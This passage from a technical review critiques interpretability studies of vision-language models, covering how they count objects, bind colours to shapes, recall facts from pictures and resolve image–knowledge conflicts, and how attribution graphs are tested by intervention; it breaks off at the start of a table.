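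They describe this as sharing more than a third of the important heads, which understates the overlap. Two lists of 20 heads that share 10 have a similarity of 10/30, so a similarity of one third means that half of each list is shared. Two random lists of 20 drawn from 784 heads would share about half a head on average.

The overlap is therefore not due to chance, but the shared heads may not be counting. The top three counting heads seem to help write the final number, and mathematics questions often have numerical answers too. The colour task, which overlapped very little with the others, has words as answers. One test would be to ask a yes-or-no question about the same dot pictures, such as "Are there more than four dots?" If the same heads still mattered, they would be more likely to handle quantity itself.

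### A running count in the image tokens

*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) studies how image tokens come to hold a count, which the handover does not explain. It uses the same model and pictures of one to nine simple shapes. Its method, CountScope, copies the activations from one region of a picture over a placeholder in a very simple second picture. If the model then answers that there are three objects, the researchers interpret the copied activations as carrying a count of three.

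In pictures with five shapes, the regions tended to carry a running count in reading order. The correct position had an average probability of 0.51 for the first shape, 0.63 for the second and 0.71 for the third. For the fourth, "five" had a higher probability (0.49) than "four" (0.34). In lists of words, the correct position had a probability of 1.00 for each of the first five words.

Hasani and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this running count by copying the last few objects of one picture over the first few of another. Suppose they copy two objects from a picture of five into a picture of four. If the model continues from the copied count, it should answer 5 + 4 − 2 = 7, although the second picture still has only four positions with objects. With an ordinary prompt, the average scores were 0.22 for one copied object, 0.42 for two and 0.49 for three, where 1 means that the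 answer moved completely to the predicted number. The model therefore often continued the count, but far from always.

Replacing only the last object had a different effect. If the replacement came from a picture with more objects, the model tended to report that picture's count. If it came from a picture with fewer, the model usually answered one less than the original count. Hasani and colleagues infer that the model uses the largest count anywhere in the picture rather than simply copying the last one.

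Much of the information about the total is in the background. In the largest pictures tested, with 10 × 10 patches, background patches gave the correct total with a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for patches containing shapes. In 3 × 3 pictures, patches containing shapes did slightly better. This may explain why an important counting head in the study by Che and colleagues attends mostly to empty parts of the picture.

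Hasani and colleagues could decode small counts starting at about layer 5, but larger ones only in later layers, as late as about layer 16. Together with the handover that begins at layer 15, this suggests that the count builds up in the image tokens during the first half of the decoder and then moves to the last prompt token. Both studies also found that the question tokens play little part. When Hasani and colleagues swapped image tokens between pictures with different counts, the score was 0.57, compared with 0.03 when they swapped question tokens.

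If larger counts need more layers, the model's depth limits how high it can count. Hasani and colleagues tried to get around this limit by drawing lines to divide the picture into four regions. Accuracy on 10 to 20 objects rose from 10.0 to 50.4 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the lines gave only 15.3 per cent. CountScope also detected more information about the correct count in the last three regions with the lines than without them.

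The running count may depend on Qwen's one-way attention. Gemma 3 uses two-way attention between image tokens, so nothing obvious would make its decoder count in reading order. Hasani and colleagues say a complete circuit for counting is still missing, and they did not identify the heads that update the count.

### Probes on simple pictures

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, used linear probes to find out where counting goes wrong. They trained the probes on several models' activations for images of one to nine coloured shapes on a black 9 × 9 grid. For LLaVA-OneVision, a probe on the last token in the final layer predicted the correct count almost perfectly, but the model's own answers were about 30 points less accurate. Alghisi and colleagues conclude that most errors come from the output layer, which turns the final vector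 into a word.

Che and colleagues object that probes on such simple pictures prove little, because a linear probe can reach over 99 per cent before the language model has processed anything. A small calculation shows why. Suppose every empty token has the vector $e$, every token with a shape has the vector $s$, and $k$ of the $n$ tokens contain a shape. The average over all tokens is

$$\bar{v} = e + \frac{k}{n}(s - e)$$

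The average moves along a straight line as $k$ increases, so a linear classifier can infer the count from the total area the shapes cover, without any part of the model counting them. An attention head that attends evenly to the whole picture would pass the same average to the last token. Alghisi and colleagues also found that the average output of the image encoder was already enough for the probe, which fits this explanation.

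The pictures used the same positions for all 24 combinations of shape and colour, which could also have helped the probe. Unless the versions of each layout were all kept in either the training set or the test set, the probe could have matched test layouts to ones from training in another colour.

Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. They retrained only the output layer, on white shapes and coloured plus signs, and tested it on coloured squares, circles, triangles and stars. Average accuracy over five models rose by 17.1 points to 78.1 per cent. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 67.5 to 81.1 per cent, still well below that of its probe. When they separately trained the layer on photographs, average accuracy on other photographs rose by 4.5 points. The final vector therefore contains information about the count that the original output layer does not use well. That information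 could be a quantity that varies with the count, such as total area, in which case the model failed at the computation that should have turned it into a number.

Che and colleagues make the same objection to Hasani and colleagues, but it applies less well there because CountScope puts activations back into the model and records the answer, rather than training a classifier. The experiments with continued counts also test the model's behaviour directly.

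Che and colleagues also trained their own probe on the average of the image tokens inside the objects. Leaving out the background removes the area signal, since the average of identical dots is the same however many there are. The probe's accuracy started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. They take this to confirm the handover, but in their own patching results the answer depends less and less on the image tokens over those layers. The probe may have missed earlier counts held in the background, or detected a count that appears in the object tokens too late to be used.

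*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trains separate probes on the last text token for the true count, the model's answer and whether that answer is wrong. This allows a comparison between the information present and the information the answer reflects. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports that linear probes can still separate quantities of stones in pictures of Go boards well beyond the training range, and argues that the models' failures are not perceptual. More stones cover more area, so area could also explain the probe result.

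### Adding numbers in a picture

Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 arrives at "3" when given a picture of an unfinished sum such as "1 + 2". In the lower layers of the graph, the image embeddings activate features for numerals, including one for numbers between 0 and 5. Other features respond to groups of three objects, or to charts where attention falls roughly on the 3 of an axis. In the middle and upper layers, a group of features responds to mathematical operations.

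In the main text, Yang and colleagues write that the model seems to compute the sum partly "within visual space", because intermediate layers contain visual features for the resulting numeral. In the supplement, they suggest that the later operation features carry out the addition "in semantic space", but they leave that part of the circuit unanalysed. Both could be true if the model uses two routes, but a single graph without an intervention cannot show how much each route contributes.

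A feature for "3" is especially hard to interpret because it may take part in the calculation or represent a result that other features have already computed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they find it difficult to tell these cases apart. The two can look the same in the attribution graph, since both receive input from the numerals and contribute to the answer "3".

Larger sums would make it easier to distinguish features that help produce an answer from features that represent it. To solve 27 + 15, a model can add 7 and 5 to get 12, then carry the 1. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so its first token should be "4". A feature that responds whenever the last digits add up to more than nine would help produce this "4" without representing it. Researchers could look for such a feature by comparing 27 + 15 with 27 + 12, which needs no carry and has an answer starting with "3".

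### The six-fingered hand

Yang and colleagues also gave Gemma a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The model answered "5". In the graph, the main path runs from the image embeddings through features associated with five to the answer. A visual feature that combines the appearance of a hand with the number five drives this path. The model seems to have associated hands with five and given that number without counting the fingers.

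Features for the number two were also active in the upper layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because hands come in pairs, but they did not test the idea.

Yang and colleagues give two accounts of what happened to the correct answer, "6". In the main text, they write that features for "6" were suppressed to the level of unrelated numbers, and that stronger signals can overshadow the model's counting circuits. In the supplement, they report that they found no feature for six, or for six objects, in the graph. The score for "6" was no higher than the scores for digits such as 1 or 7.

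Overshadowing requires a signal for six that is outweighed by a stronger one, and the graph provides no evidence of such a signal. The low score for "6" is consistent both with overshadowing and with the model having no count of six. Switching off the feature that links hands with five could help to decide between these explanations. "6" should then gain more than the other digits if the model has a weaker count of six, and no more than "7" or "1" if it doesn't.

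## Circuits for recognition, factual recall and hallucination

The clearest published graphs for Gemma 3 describe recognition, where the model only has to name what is in the picture. Answering a question about it takes more steps, because the model also has to recall a fact, find the right object among several, or resolve a conflict between the image and what it learned in training.

### Recognising Mars and a sea otter

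Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 names the planet in the photograph of Mars. Early visual features, such as one for planets in general, feed into increasingly specific ones. The paths converge on a single feature that responds both to the word "Mars" and to the planet's appearance. This feature contributes more than any other to the score for "Mars".

In the lower-middle layers, the planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although neither is in the photograph. Yang and colleagues call this an "association of ideas" that the model has learned from pictures. A simpler explanation may be that these features respond to bright objects on black backgrounds. The researchers named the features after the pictures that activate them most, and many pictures of spacecraft show a bright object against a black sky, as a photograph of Mars does. Testing the features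 on pictures of a shuttle on a runway and of a lamp in a dark room would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The sea otter picture strongly activated a feature for sea lions. This feature was already in the graph for the first token, "sea", so that word cannot have triggered it. Other features responded to pictures of animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea cucumbers, and to the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where most sea otters live.

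Yang and colleagues also found features in high layers that respond to sea otters, seals and beavers alike. They conclude that the decoder keeps a visual representation space, where things that look alike are close together regardless of meaning. But these animals are all furry mammals that swim, so they are similar in meaning too. A better test would use things that look alike but have little else in common, such as a wet otter and a wet brown rock.

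### How deep do image and word merge?

According to Yang and colleagues, features that stand for the same thing in pictures and in text appear only from about layer 20 of 34. Earlier layers mostly have separate features for the two. The numeral features low in their graph of a written sum are an exception, which suggests that simple content may merge earlier than objects do.

They are also inconsistent about depth, linking the merging of image and text to the middle layers, around layer 15, in one place and to the final layers in another. All of this comes from one model and a few graphs that people interpreted by hand. Each graph contains only the features that influenced one answer, so a layer without joint features in the Mars graph may have many for other subjects.

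Researchers would get a better estimate by randomly sampling features from every layer and checking how many respond to the same thing in both pictures and text. With 200 features per layer, this would take about 136 H100 hours at the rate Yang and colleagues report.

Information about an object can also reach the text positions long before any joint feature appears. Venhoff and colleagues trained linear probes on the question tokens of Gemma-3-12B, a larger version of the model. At every layer, the probes could identify which of 50 kinds of object was in the picture. A probe can detect the object in whatever form the model represents it, so this result is compatible with joint features appearing at layer 20. The timing matters for questions that need a fact about the object.

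### Recall in two steps

Suppose a model gets a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and has to name the country it is in. It has to recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina.

When a question includes a glacier's name, the name's tokens enter at the first layer, and MLP blocks in the early layers add facts associated with it. Attention heads in later layers then move the relevant fact to the last token. When the question instead comes with a photograph of the glacier, the model may not recognise it until the middle layers. Each layer runs only once per token, so if recognition happens at layer 15, the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 14 have already run and can't add what they store about the glacier.

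To see whether this happens, Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 vision-language models with their text-only counterparts, or with the same model given the name in text. They first asked each model what a picture from Wikipedia showed and discarded the question if the model answered wrongly, so the comparison covers only things the model can recognise. Eleven of the 14 models recalled fewer facts from the picture than from the name. The table shows the accuracy of six models in per cent, for direct answers and when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

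| Model | Name, direct | Picture, direct | Name, reasoning | Picture, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The losses in the LLaVA models are too large to be chance. Losses of 2 to 4 points are less certain, because with 1,000 questions the standard error of a difference is about 2 points if the two sets of answers are independent. The results don't support comparisons between models, because each model was tested on the things it could recognise.

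The probes support the explanation about timing. In three LLaVA-style models, they could not reliably identify the object until the middle-to-late layers, but in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B they succeeded at every layer. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the early recognition to training, since Gemma learned from images and text together and Qwen had over 4 trillion tokens of multimodal training. However, GPT-4.1 wrote each question knowing what the picture showed, so the wording may have helped the probes. Any help must have been small, or the probes would also have done well in the early layers of the LLaVA-style models.

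Venhoff and colleagues tested the same idea causally by copying early MLP outputs from the text-only model into LLaVA. Patching worked better at the positions they chose than at random ones, but they chose those positions by estimating where the patch would push LLaVA most strongly towards the text-only model's answer. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the search itself. A fairer control would run the same search with MLP outputs for an unrelated name.

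Reasoning can help because the model may name what the picture shows before it answers. The name then enters the decoder as text at the first layer, where the early MLP blocks can process it. This fits the results for Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5-13B, which gained much more on pictures than on names. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not benefit, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to its less structured responses. Reasoning may also help in other ways, since it raised the accuracy of every text-only model in the comparison.

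In an earlier study of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggested that the model uses so many layers to process the image that too few remain for recall. If so, adding layers at the end might help. But if the facts are in the early layers, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, the added layers would help only if they stored the facts too.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026), a text-only study, helps establish what counts as late. It separates a factual prompt into a relation, such as "the capital of", and an entity, such as "France". At the last token, information about the relation began to control the answer 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the entity did, even though the entity information was available at the entity's own token from the earliest layers. So entity information normally reaches the last token late, even when recall works. To find out whether recognition comes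 too late in a vision-language model, researchers have to look at the image and question tokens instead.

### Tying a colour to the right object

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a model has to track which colour belongs to which shape. This is called the binding problem.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B solves it by using an object's position as an index. They gave it pictures of coloured shapes with unfinished captions such as "This is an image with a red square and a", which the model had to complete with the remaining object. The process they describe has three stages:

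1. In roughly layers 5–15, the words that describe the square pick up the square's position in the picture.
2. In layers 18–21, "position ID heads" at the last token attend to the objects already described and work out the position of the remaining one.
3. In layers 21–27, "feature retrieval heads" attend to the image patches at that position and collect the object's colour and shape.

To separate the two kinds of head, Assouel and colleagues used two counterfactual pictures. In one, the square and the circle swap places. Suppose the square is on the left in the original and the circle is on the left in the counterfactual. The caption mentions the square, so the missing object is the circle, and in the counterfactual run the position heads point to the left. Copying their output into the original run should make the model attend to the square on the left and answer "red". Copying the output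 of the retrieval heads should change nothing, because the missing object is a blue circle in both pictures.

In the other counterfactual, a green triangle replaces the blue circle at the same position. Copying the retrieval heads' output should then change the answer to "green", while copying the position heads' output should have no effect. Each test used 50 samples and picked out a different group of heads, in the layers listed above.

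Their strongest evidence comes from changing the keys, the vectors that attention heads use to decide where to attend. The pictures showed four objects in a 2 × 2 grid, and the model had to name the colour of a given shape. For two positions $A$ and $B$, Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the keys over many pictures and used it to swap the positions:

$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}\left[k_B - k_A\right], \qquad k_A' = k_A + D_{A \to B}, \qquad k_B' = k_B - D_{A \to B}$$

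Here $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the keys of the image patches at the two positions. Different objects appear at each position, so their colours and shapes largely cancel out in the average, and what remains depends on position. The swap does not change the value vectors, so the patches still hold the same colours. If the heads find an object by its position, they should read the colour of the wrong object.

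They did so in 93 to 99 per cent of cases when the swap covered layers 21–28. The swap worked far less well when it covered the layers before 21, which fits the proposed stages. It also worked far less well when it covered all layers, which is harder to explain because these include layers 21–28. Changing the keys in the early layers may have disrupted the search for the named shape.

Assouel and colleagues then tested whether this mechanism causes the model's mistakes. Qwen makes more errors when objects share colours or shapes, and its representation of position is weaker in such pictures. The researchers replaced the vector at the last token in layer 18 with the average vector for the same target position in pictures of clearly different objects. Accuracy rose from 89 to 94 per cent in 3 × 3 grids and from 59 to 70 per cent in 4 × 4 grids. For pictures of clearly different objects, accuracy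 was 99 per cent in 3 × 3 grids and 79 per cent in 4 × 4 grids.

The replacement vector contains the correct target position, so this result shows that the model can often find the right features once it has the position. But the replacement might also have raised the 79 per cent score for clearly different objects. Testing it on those pictures would show how much of the gain is specific to the harder pictures.

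*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on images makes models rely less on position and more on content, which looks like the opposite tendency. The difference is partly in terminology. *Seeing to Generalize* uses "positional" for finding an item by its place in a sequence, such as "the second entity", and "symbolic" for matching the item's content, while Assouel and colleagues use "symbolic" for an index based on position in the picture. A model may well need both methods. To name the colour of the square, it has to find the square by its shape before it can use the square's position. Assouel and colleagues studied only Qwen2-VL-7B, so other models may combine the two methods differently.

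### When the picture contradicts what the model has learned

When Gemma answered five for a six-fingered hand, its prior knowledge overrode the picture. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the picture usually overrode prior knowledge. It paired pictures of absurd scenes with unfinished sentences, such as a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, Gemma-3-12B gave "moon" a probability of about 100 per cent. With it, "moon" fell to 0.02 per cent and "sun" rose to 44 per cent. Across more than 430 pictures, LLaVA-NeXT-7B ranked the common-sense word above the word that fitted the picture only 27 per cent of the time, and Gemma did so 24 per cent of the time.

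To find the parts responsible, Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head at the last token. They picked the 20 heads that most favoured the common-sense word and the 20 that most favoured the picture's word. Both groups were concentrated in the final layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads favouring the picture's word gave about 60 per cent of their attention to the image, while those favouring the common-sense word gave less than 30 per cent. MLP blocks tended to favour the common-sense word.

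Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the picture heads' attention to image tokens by $1 - \lambda$ and the knowledge heads' attention to text tokens by $1 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a picture head's weight on the image would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. At the best setting, the common-sense word won 74 per cent of the time in LLaVA-NeXT and 83 per cent in Gemma. The opposite change reduced LLaVA-NeXT's figure to 16 per cent. Making the change in 100 random heads had little effect. A second dataset gave similar results. They give Gemma's starting point as 18 per cent here and 24 per cent elsewhere.

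The picture heads' attention also shows where in the picture the contradiction is. Removing the 10 to 30 per cent of patches they attended to most made LLaVA-NeXT favour the common-sense word much more often, while removing random patches changed little. In 20 pictures with outlined objects, Gemma's picture heads gave a patch of the odd object a median of 4.4 times as much attention as a background patch.

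Suppressing these heads' attention to the image did not reduce accuracy on POPE, a standard test of yes-or-no questions about pictures. Ortu and colleagues therefore argue that the heads act only when a picture conflicts with the model's knowledge. This evidence is weak because the heads may help the model name what is in a picture, which yes-or-no questions do not require. A fairer test would ask the model to name objects in ordinary pictures.

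*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tests models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, with questions about either the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour. When asked for the usual colour, five models answered correctly for 18 to 56 per cent of the recoloured pictures, compared with over 90 per cent of the originals.

For pictures where the models answered both questions correctly, switching off the heads that carried the difference between the two prompts changed 68 to 96 per cent of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture. It changed at most 7.5 per cent of the answers about the picture. The paper concludes that models report the picture by default and need a small set of heads to override it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the set is 21 of 784 heads. The paper's figure of 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of heads also includes heads with the opposite effect,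 which were ablated separately.

The asymmetry may have another explanation. Only the prompt differed between the two runs, so the selected heads may carry the instruction rather than the knowledge. If the word "usually" no longer reaches the last token, the model may answer as though the question were about the picture. The paper acknowledges this possibility. When heads were selected by changing the picture instead of the prompt, switching them off changed between 1.8 and 40.6 per cent of the answers about the picture. In at least one model, then, reading the picture also depends on identifiable heads, and how strong the "default" looks depends partly on how researchers choose the heads.

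### Do robot models follow the instruction or the scene?

Vision-language-action models extend the same design to robots. They process camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the left plate", and a separate module, the action expert, turns the result into movements. If the scene makes the task obvious, the model could succeed without using the instruction.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two such models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household-style tasks and altered the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms, reversing directions, naming objects that were not in the scene, or deleting the instruction. They then patched activations from the original instruction into the action expert and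 measured how the error in the predicted movement changed.

In GR00T, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. This suggests that the model uses direction words but takes the object largely from the scene. The results for π0.5 are less reliable because most come from attribution patching. Its estimates correlated at 0.95 with real patching in GR00T but at only 0.09 in π0.5, where the estimate for reversed directions had the wrong sign.

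A large effect does not show that the model understands the instruction, because Wulff and Cangelosi always measured the error against the original demonstration. If the demonstration shows a cup going on the left plate and the altered instruction says "right", an obedient robot and a confused one both move away from the demonstration. Checking whether the predicted movement goes towards the right-hand plate would distinguish them.

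A small effect is also ambiguous. Both models had been fine-tuned on these ten tasks, so the layout of the scene may have been enough to identify the task. Grant and colleagues (2026), whose work Wulff and Cangelosi discuss, found that fine-tuned robot models behaved almost normally without an instruction when given the visual activations from a normal run. The scene may therefore be enough for a model to complete a familiar task, even though the wording still influences its movements.

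### Predicting hallucination from the shape of a graph

Research on conflict has focused on the parts of a model that produce a particular kind of answer. Damianos and colleagues took a more general approach and tried to predict whether an answer is a hallucination from the shape of its attribution graph. They collected 150 answers from Gemma-3-4B to questions from HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark. GPT-5 labeled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct.

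They described each answer's graph with five measures:

- Path depth is the average number of nodes on a path.
- Layer span is the number of layers a path crosses.
- Token distance is how far apart the two ends of a path are in the sequence.
- Contribution entropy is higher when activation is spread more evenly over many features.
- Top feature share is the strongest feature's share of the total activation.

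| Measure | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path depth | 3.138 | 3.129 | −0.3% |
| Layer span | 32.30 | 32.34 | +0.1% |
| Token distance | 69.6 | 64.5 | −7.3% |
| Contribution entropy | 3.748 | 3.705 | −1.1% |
| Top feature share | 0.0502 | 0.0531 | +5.8% |

The last three differences are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level but small. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the average entropies correspond to about 42 equally active features for correct answers and 41 for hallucinated ones. Damianos and colleagues do not report the spread within each group, so the table does not show how much the groups overlap.

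A logistic regression trained on the five measures had a cross-validated AUC of 0.68. This means that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The balanced accuracy was 0.60. If the classifier were equally accurate on both groups, it would detect 60 of the 100 hallucinations and wrongly flag 20 of the 50 correct answers.

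The AUC is uncertain because there are so few answers. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.59 to 0.77, much wider than the ±0.02 that Damianos and colleagues report. Their random classifier also scored 0.55 instead of 0.50, which shows how much the result can vary by chance.

It is also unclear what the classifier relies on. Layer span has the second-largest influence on its predictions, although average layer span is almost the same in both groups. Damianos and colleagues describe the influence scores as averages of absolute values, but two of the scores are negative, so at least the description must be wrong.

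Token distance has the largest influence, but it may reflect little more than answer length. In a longer answer, the later words are further from the image and the question. If correct answers tend to be longer, their paths will be longer too, whatever the model is doing internally. The labels could make this worse if GPT-5 is more likely to accept long, detailed answers. People could check this by labelling a sample of the answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts.

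Damianos and colleagues compared their classifier only with random guessing and with always predicting a hallucination. They did not test answer length or the probability the model assigned to its own words, which can both be measured without a transcoder or a graph. If either predicts hallucinations as well as the five measures do, there is little reason to compute graphs for this purpose.

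## Testing a traced circuit by changing its features

An attribution graph implies testable predictions. If the graph for the Mars photograph is right, weakening its Mars features should weaken the later features they feed and lower the score for "Mars". Features on other paths, such as those that respond to the word "planet" in the prompt, should change much less.

### From a graph to a prediction

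It helps to write the prediction down first. A graph has so many features that some will change after almost any edit, and it is easy to find an explanation afterwards. A test then goes as follows:

1. Choose a feature or a group of features, and write down which later features and which answers should change, in which direction and by roughly how much.
2. Run the model normally and record the activations.
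3. Run it again with the chosen features set to new values.
4. Compare the later features and the logit difference with the prediction.
5. Repeat this on many images, including some that played no part in finding the circuit.

For the third step, Yang and colleagues take the difference between the target value $v$ and the feature's normal activation $z(x)$, and add that multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d$ to the residual stream $h$:

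$$\Delta z = v - z(x), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \Delta z\, d$$

Setting a feature's activation to zero removes the feature, and setting it above its normal value amplifies it. Suppose a Mars feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.3 to a later feature. Setting the Mars feature to zero should lower the later feature's score by 1.2 through the direct connection, and paths through other features may change that score further. The graph assumes fixed attention weights. If the model recomputes them after the edit, the result can differ from the prediction even when every edge is correct, so the test is worth running both with fixed attention weights and with recomputed ones.

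Edits can also interact because decoder directions overlap. If the Mars direction is (1, 0) and the Earth direction is (0.6, 0.8), lowering Mars from 4 to 0 and raising Earth from 0 to 5 adds −4 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1, 4). The vector's component along the Mars direction falls by only 1 instead of the intended 4.

### Removing, keeping and transplanting

Removing a feature tests whether the model needs it. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still use the feature, because other features can carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind an assistant's personas, found in a preliminary check that removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour known to depend on it. Removing a whole group of similar features is therefore a fairer test. Even when removing a feature changes the behaviour, the feature may be necessary only on the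 tested inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that another feature can compensate for its loss on other inputs.

To test whether a circuit is enough on its own, researchers keep it unchanged, switch everything else to counterfactual values, and measure faithfulness, as they do for circuits of heads and neurons. With transcoders, they also have to decide what to do with the error nodes. Error nodes that keep their values from the Mars run may supply the answer that the circuit was supposed to produce. Yang and colleagues do not report a faithfulness score for any of their circuits.

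To test what information part of a circuit carries, researchers copy its activations from a second run into the first and check whether the information comes with them. These transplants are most useful when the expected answer is one that neither run would give on its own. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) gives an example with a two-step calculation. In the first run, the intermediate result is 2 and the second step adds 3. In the second run, the intermediate result is 12 and the final answer is 11. If a vector copied from the second run carries the intermediate result, the first run should now answer 12 + 3 = 15. An answer of 11 would mean that the vector carried the final answer.

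In that experiment, the model's answer changed in only 13 of 384 trials, and the changes did not support the prediction. The intermediate result may still exist in the model, because each trial replaced the vector at only one token after one layer, and the information could be spread over several tokens.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had more success with the vector at the last token, in several models including Gemma-3-4B. It used 100 pairs of inputs for most models and calculated confidence bands. Copying the vector from one run into the other left the answer unchanged in early layers and produced the first run's answer in late layers. In the middle layers, the model gave the answer that its current input had at the position the first run pointed to. The vector there apparently carried a position that the model had not yet turned into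 an answer.

### Exchanging Mars for Earth

Yang and colleagues' main intervention is also a kind of transplant. They traced the prompt "This is the planet" once with a photograph of Mars and once with a photograph of Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the visual features for Earth from the Earth graph. The later features and the output all changed to concepts related to Earth.

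They call this circuit patching, a term they also use for moving a whole sub-circuit from one run to another. Here they set selected features to chosen values. The later features changed along with the answer, which is more informative than a change in the answer alone because it matches the path in the graph, from visual features in the middle layers to joint features for the planet and then to the word.

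However, the exchange combines two edits, suppressing the Mars features and activating the Earth features, and the second might have been enough on its own. If so, the result would show that the Earth features can produce "Earth", but not that the Mars features were necessary for the model to output "Mars". Running each edit separately would settle this.

A larger limitation is that Yang and colleagues made all their edits in the replacement model and judged the results by eye. They report no success rate over many pairs of pictures, and their supplement adds graphs but no further interventions. This evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that interventions confirm the circuits are causally meaningful.

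Adding the transcoders' errors back does not solve the problem because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, those errors are specific to one input. When a researcher replaces Mars features with Earth features, later MLP blocks receive new inputs, on which their transcoders would make different errors. The edited replacement model can then output "Earth" while the original model, given the same edit, outputs something else.

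Repeating the exchange in the original model should be easy, since the update only adds a vector to the residual stream. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) makes this kind of edit in unmodified vision-language models, using sparse autoencoders. It decodes the features before and after the edit and adds only the difference to the original vector, so any part of that vector the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays unchanged.

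### Removing patches of the picture

Researchers can also test a graph from the input side, by removing the parts of the picture that it marks as important. Damianos and colleagues did this to compare transcoders with SAEs. They used photographs from Flickr30K and looked mainly at nouns and adjectives in the captions. For each word, they scored a feature's contribution as

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

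where $f_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction, and $g$ the slope of the word's score with respect to the MLP block's output. They aggregated these contributions for each image patch, zeroed the top 1, 5 or 10 patches, and measured the word's probability and the entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain of the next word.

In the published examples, removing patches chosen with transcoders lowered the probability and raised the entropy more than removing patches chosen with SAEs. The difference was clearest with 5 or 10 patches. But the paper gives no averages over photographs, so its claim of "stronger and more stable effects" rests on individual examples. It also gives no results for removing random patches.

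It is also unclear what the comparison says about features. If aggregating means adding up, the individual features disappear from a patch's score. In each layer,

$$\sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot g) = \Big(\sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big) \cdot g = (\hat{y} - b) \cdot g$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the reconstructed MLP output and $b$ the dictionary's constant term. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same output, with almost the same average error. Their rankings can then differ only because of the remaining errors and the constants, whatever the features represent. Multiplying the real MLP output by $g$ would rank the patches without any dictionary, and would make a good baseline.

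### The control with irrelevant pictures

In Damianos and colleagues' control with irrelevant photographs, zeroing the top-ranked patches barely affected the answers. They take this as evidence that transcoders respond selectively to meaningful visual information, but zeroing randomly ranked patches would also have had little effect, because the answers never depended on the photographs.

The result does show that zeroing ten patches does not disturb the model enough to make it get unrelated answers wrong. To test the ranking, researchers need questions that depend on the picture, and should compare zeroing the top patches with zeroing the same number of random ones.

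The attribution graphs from this control are more informative than a ranking, because a ranking always has a top ten, while a graph can show no path from the image to the answer. The method could therefore have failed here by producing strong false paths. In the published examples it did not, and the graphs contained very few connections between the image tokens and the answer.

The sparse graphs are still limited evidence, because pruning could hide many small contributions made by the picture. Comparing the picture's total contribution before pruning would avoid this. It would also help to keep the same picture and change only the question, for example from "How many dogs are there?" to "What is 20 + 30?"

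### When two sets of features combine badly

Circuits usually contain several groups of features, so researchers also need to know whether they can change two groups together. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B. The main test pictures show shapes on a 4 × 4 grid and come with seven types of question, such as counting or completing a pattern. Zhou trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 21 of 36, where a probe could identify the type of question with 99.4 per cent accuracy.

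From this SAE, Zhou selected two sets of features. The "pattern" set was more active for pattern questions than for other types, and the "global" set was more active for complex reasoning than for plain captioning. Zhou then multiplied the features' activations at the image tokens by a factor $\lambda$:

$$h' = h + \sum_{j \in S} (\lambda - 1)\, z_j\, d_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of features. Zhou used $\lambda = 2$ for the pattern set and $\lambda = 0.5$ for both sets together, because these values changed the residual stream by almost the same amount. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the share of answers that changed, for 1,500 questions per collection. Zhou chose the features using the synthetic pictures and reused them for the other four collections.

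| Questions | Normal accuracy (%) | Pattern set, accuracy | Pattern set, answers changed | Both sets, accuracy | Both sets, answers changed |
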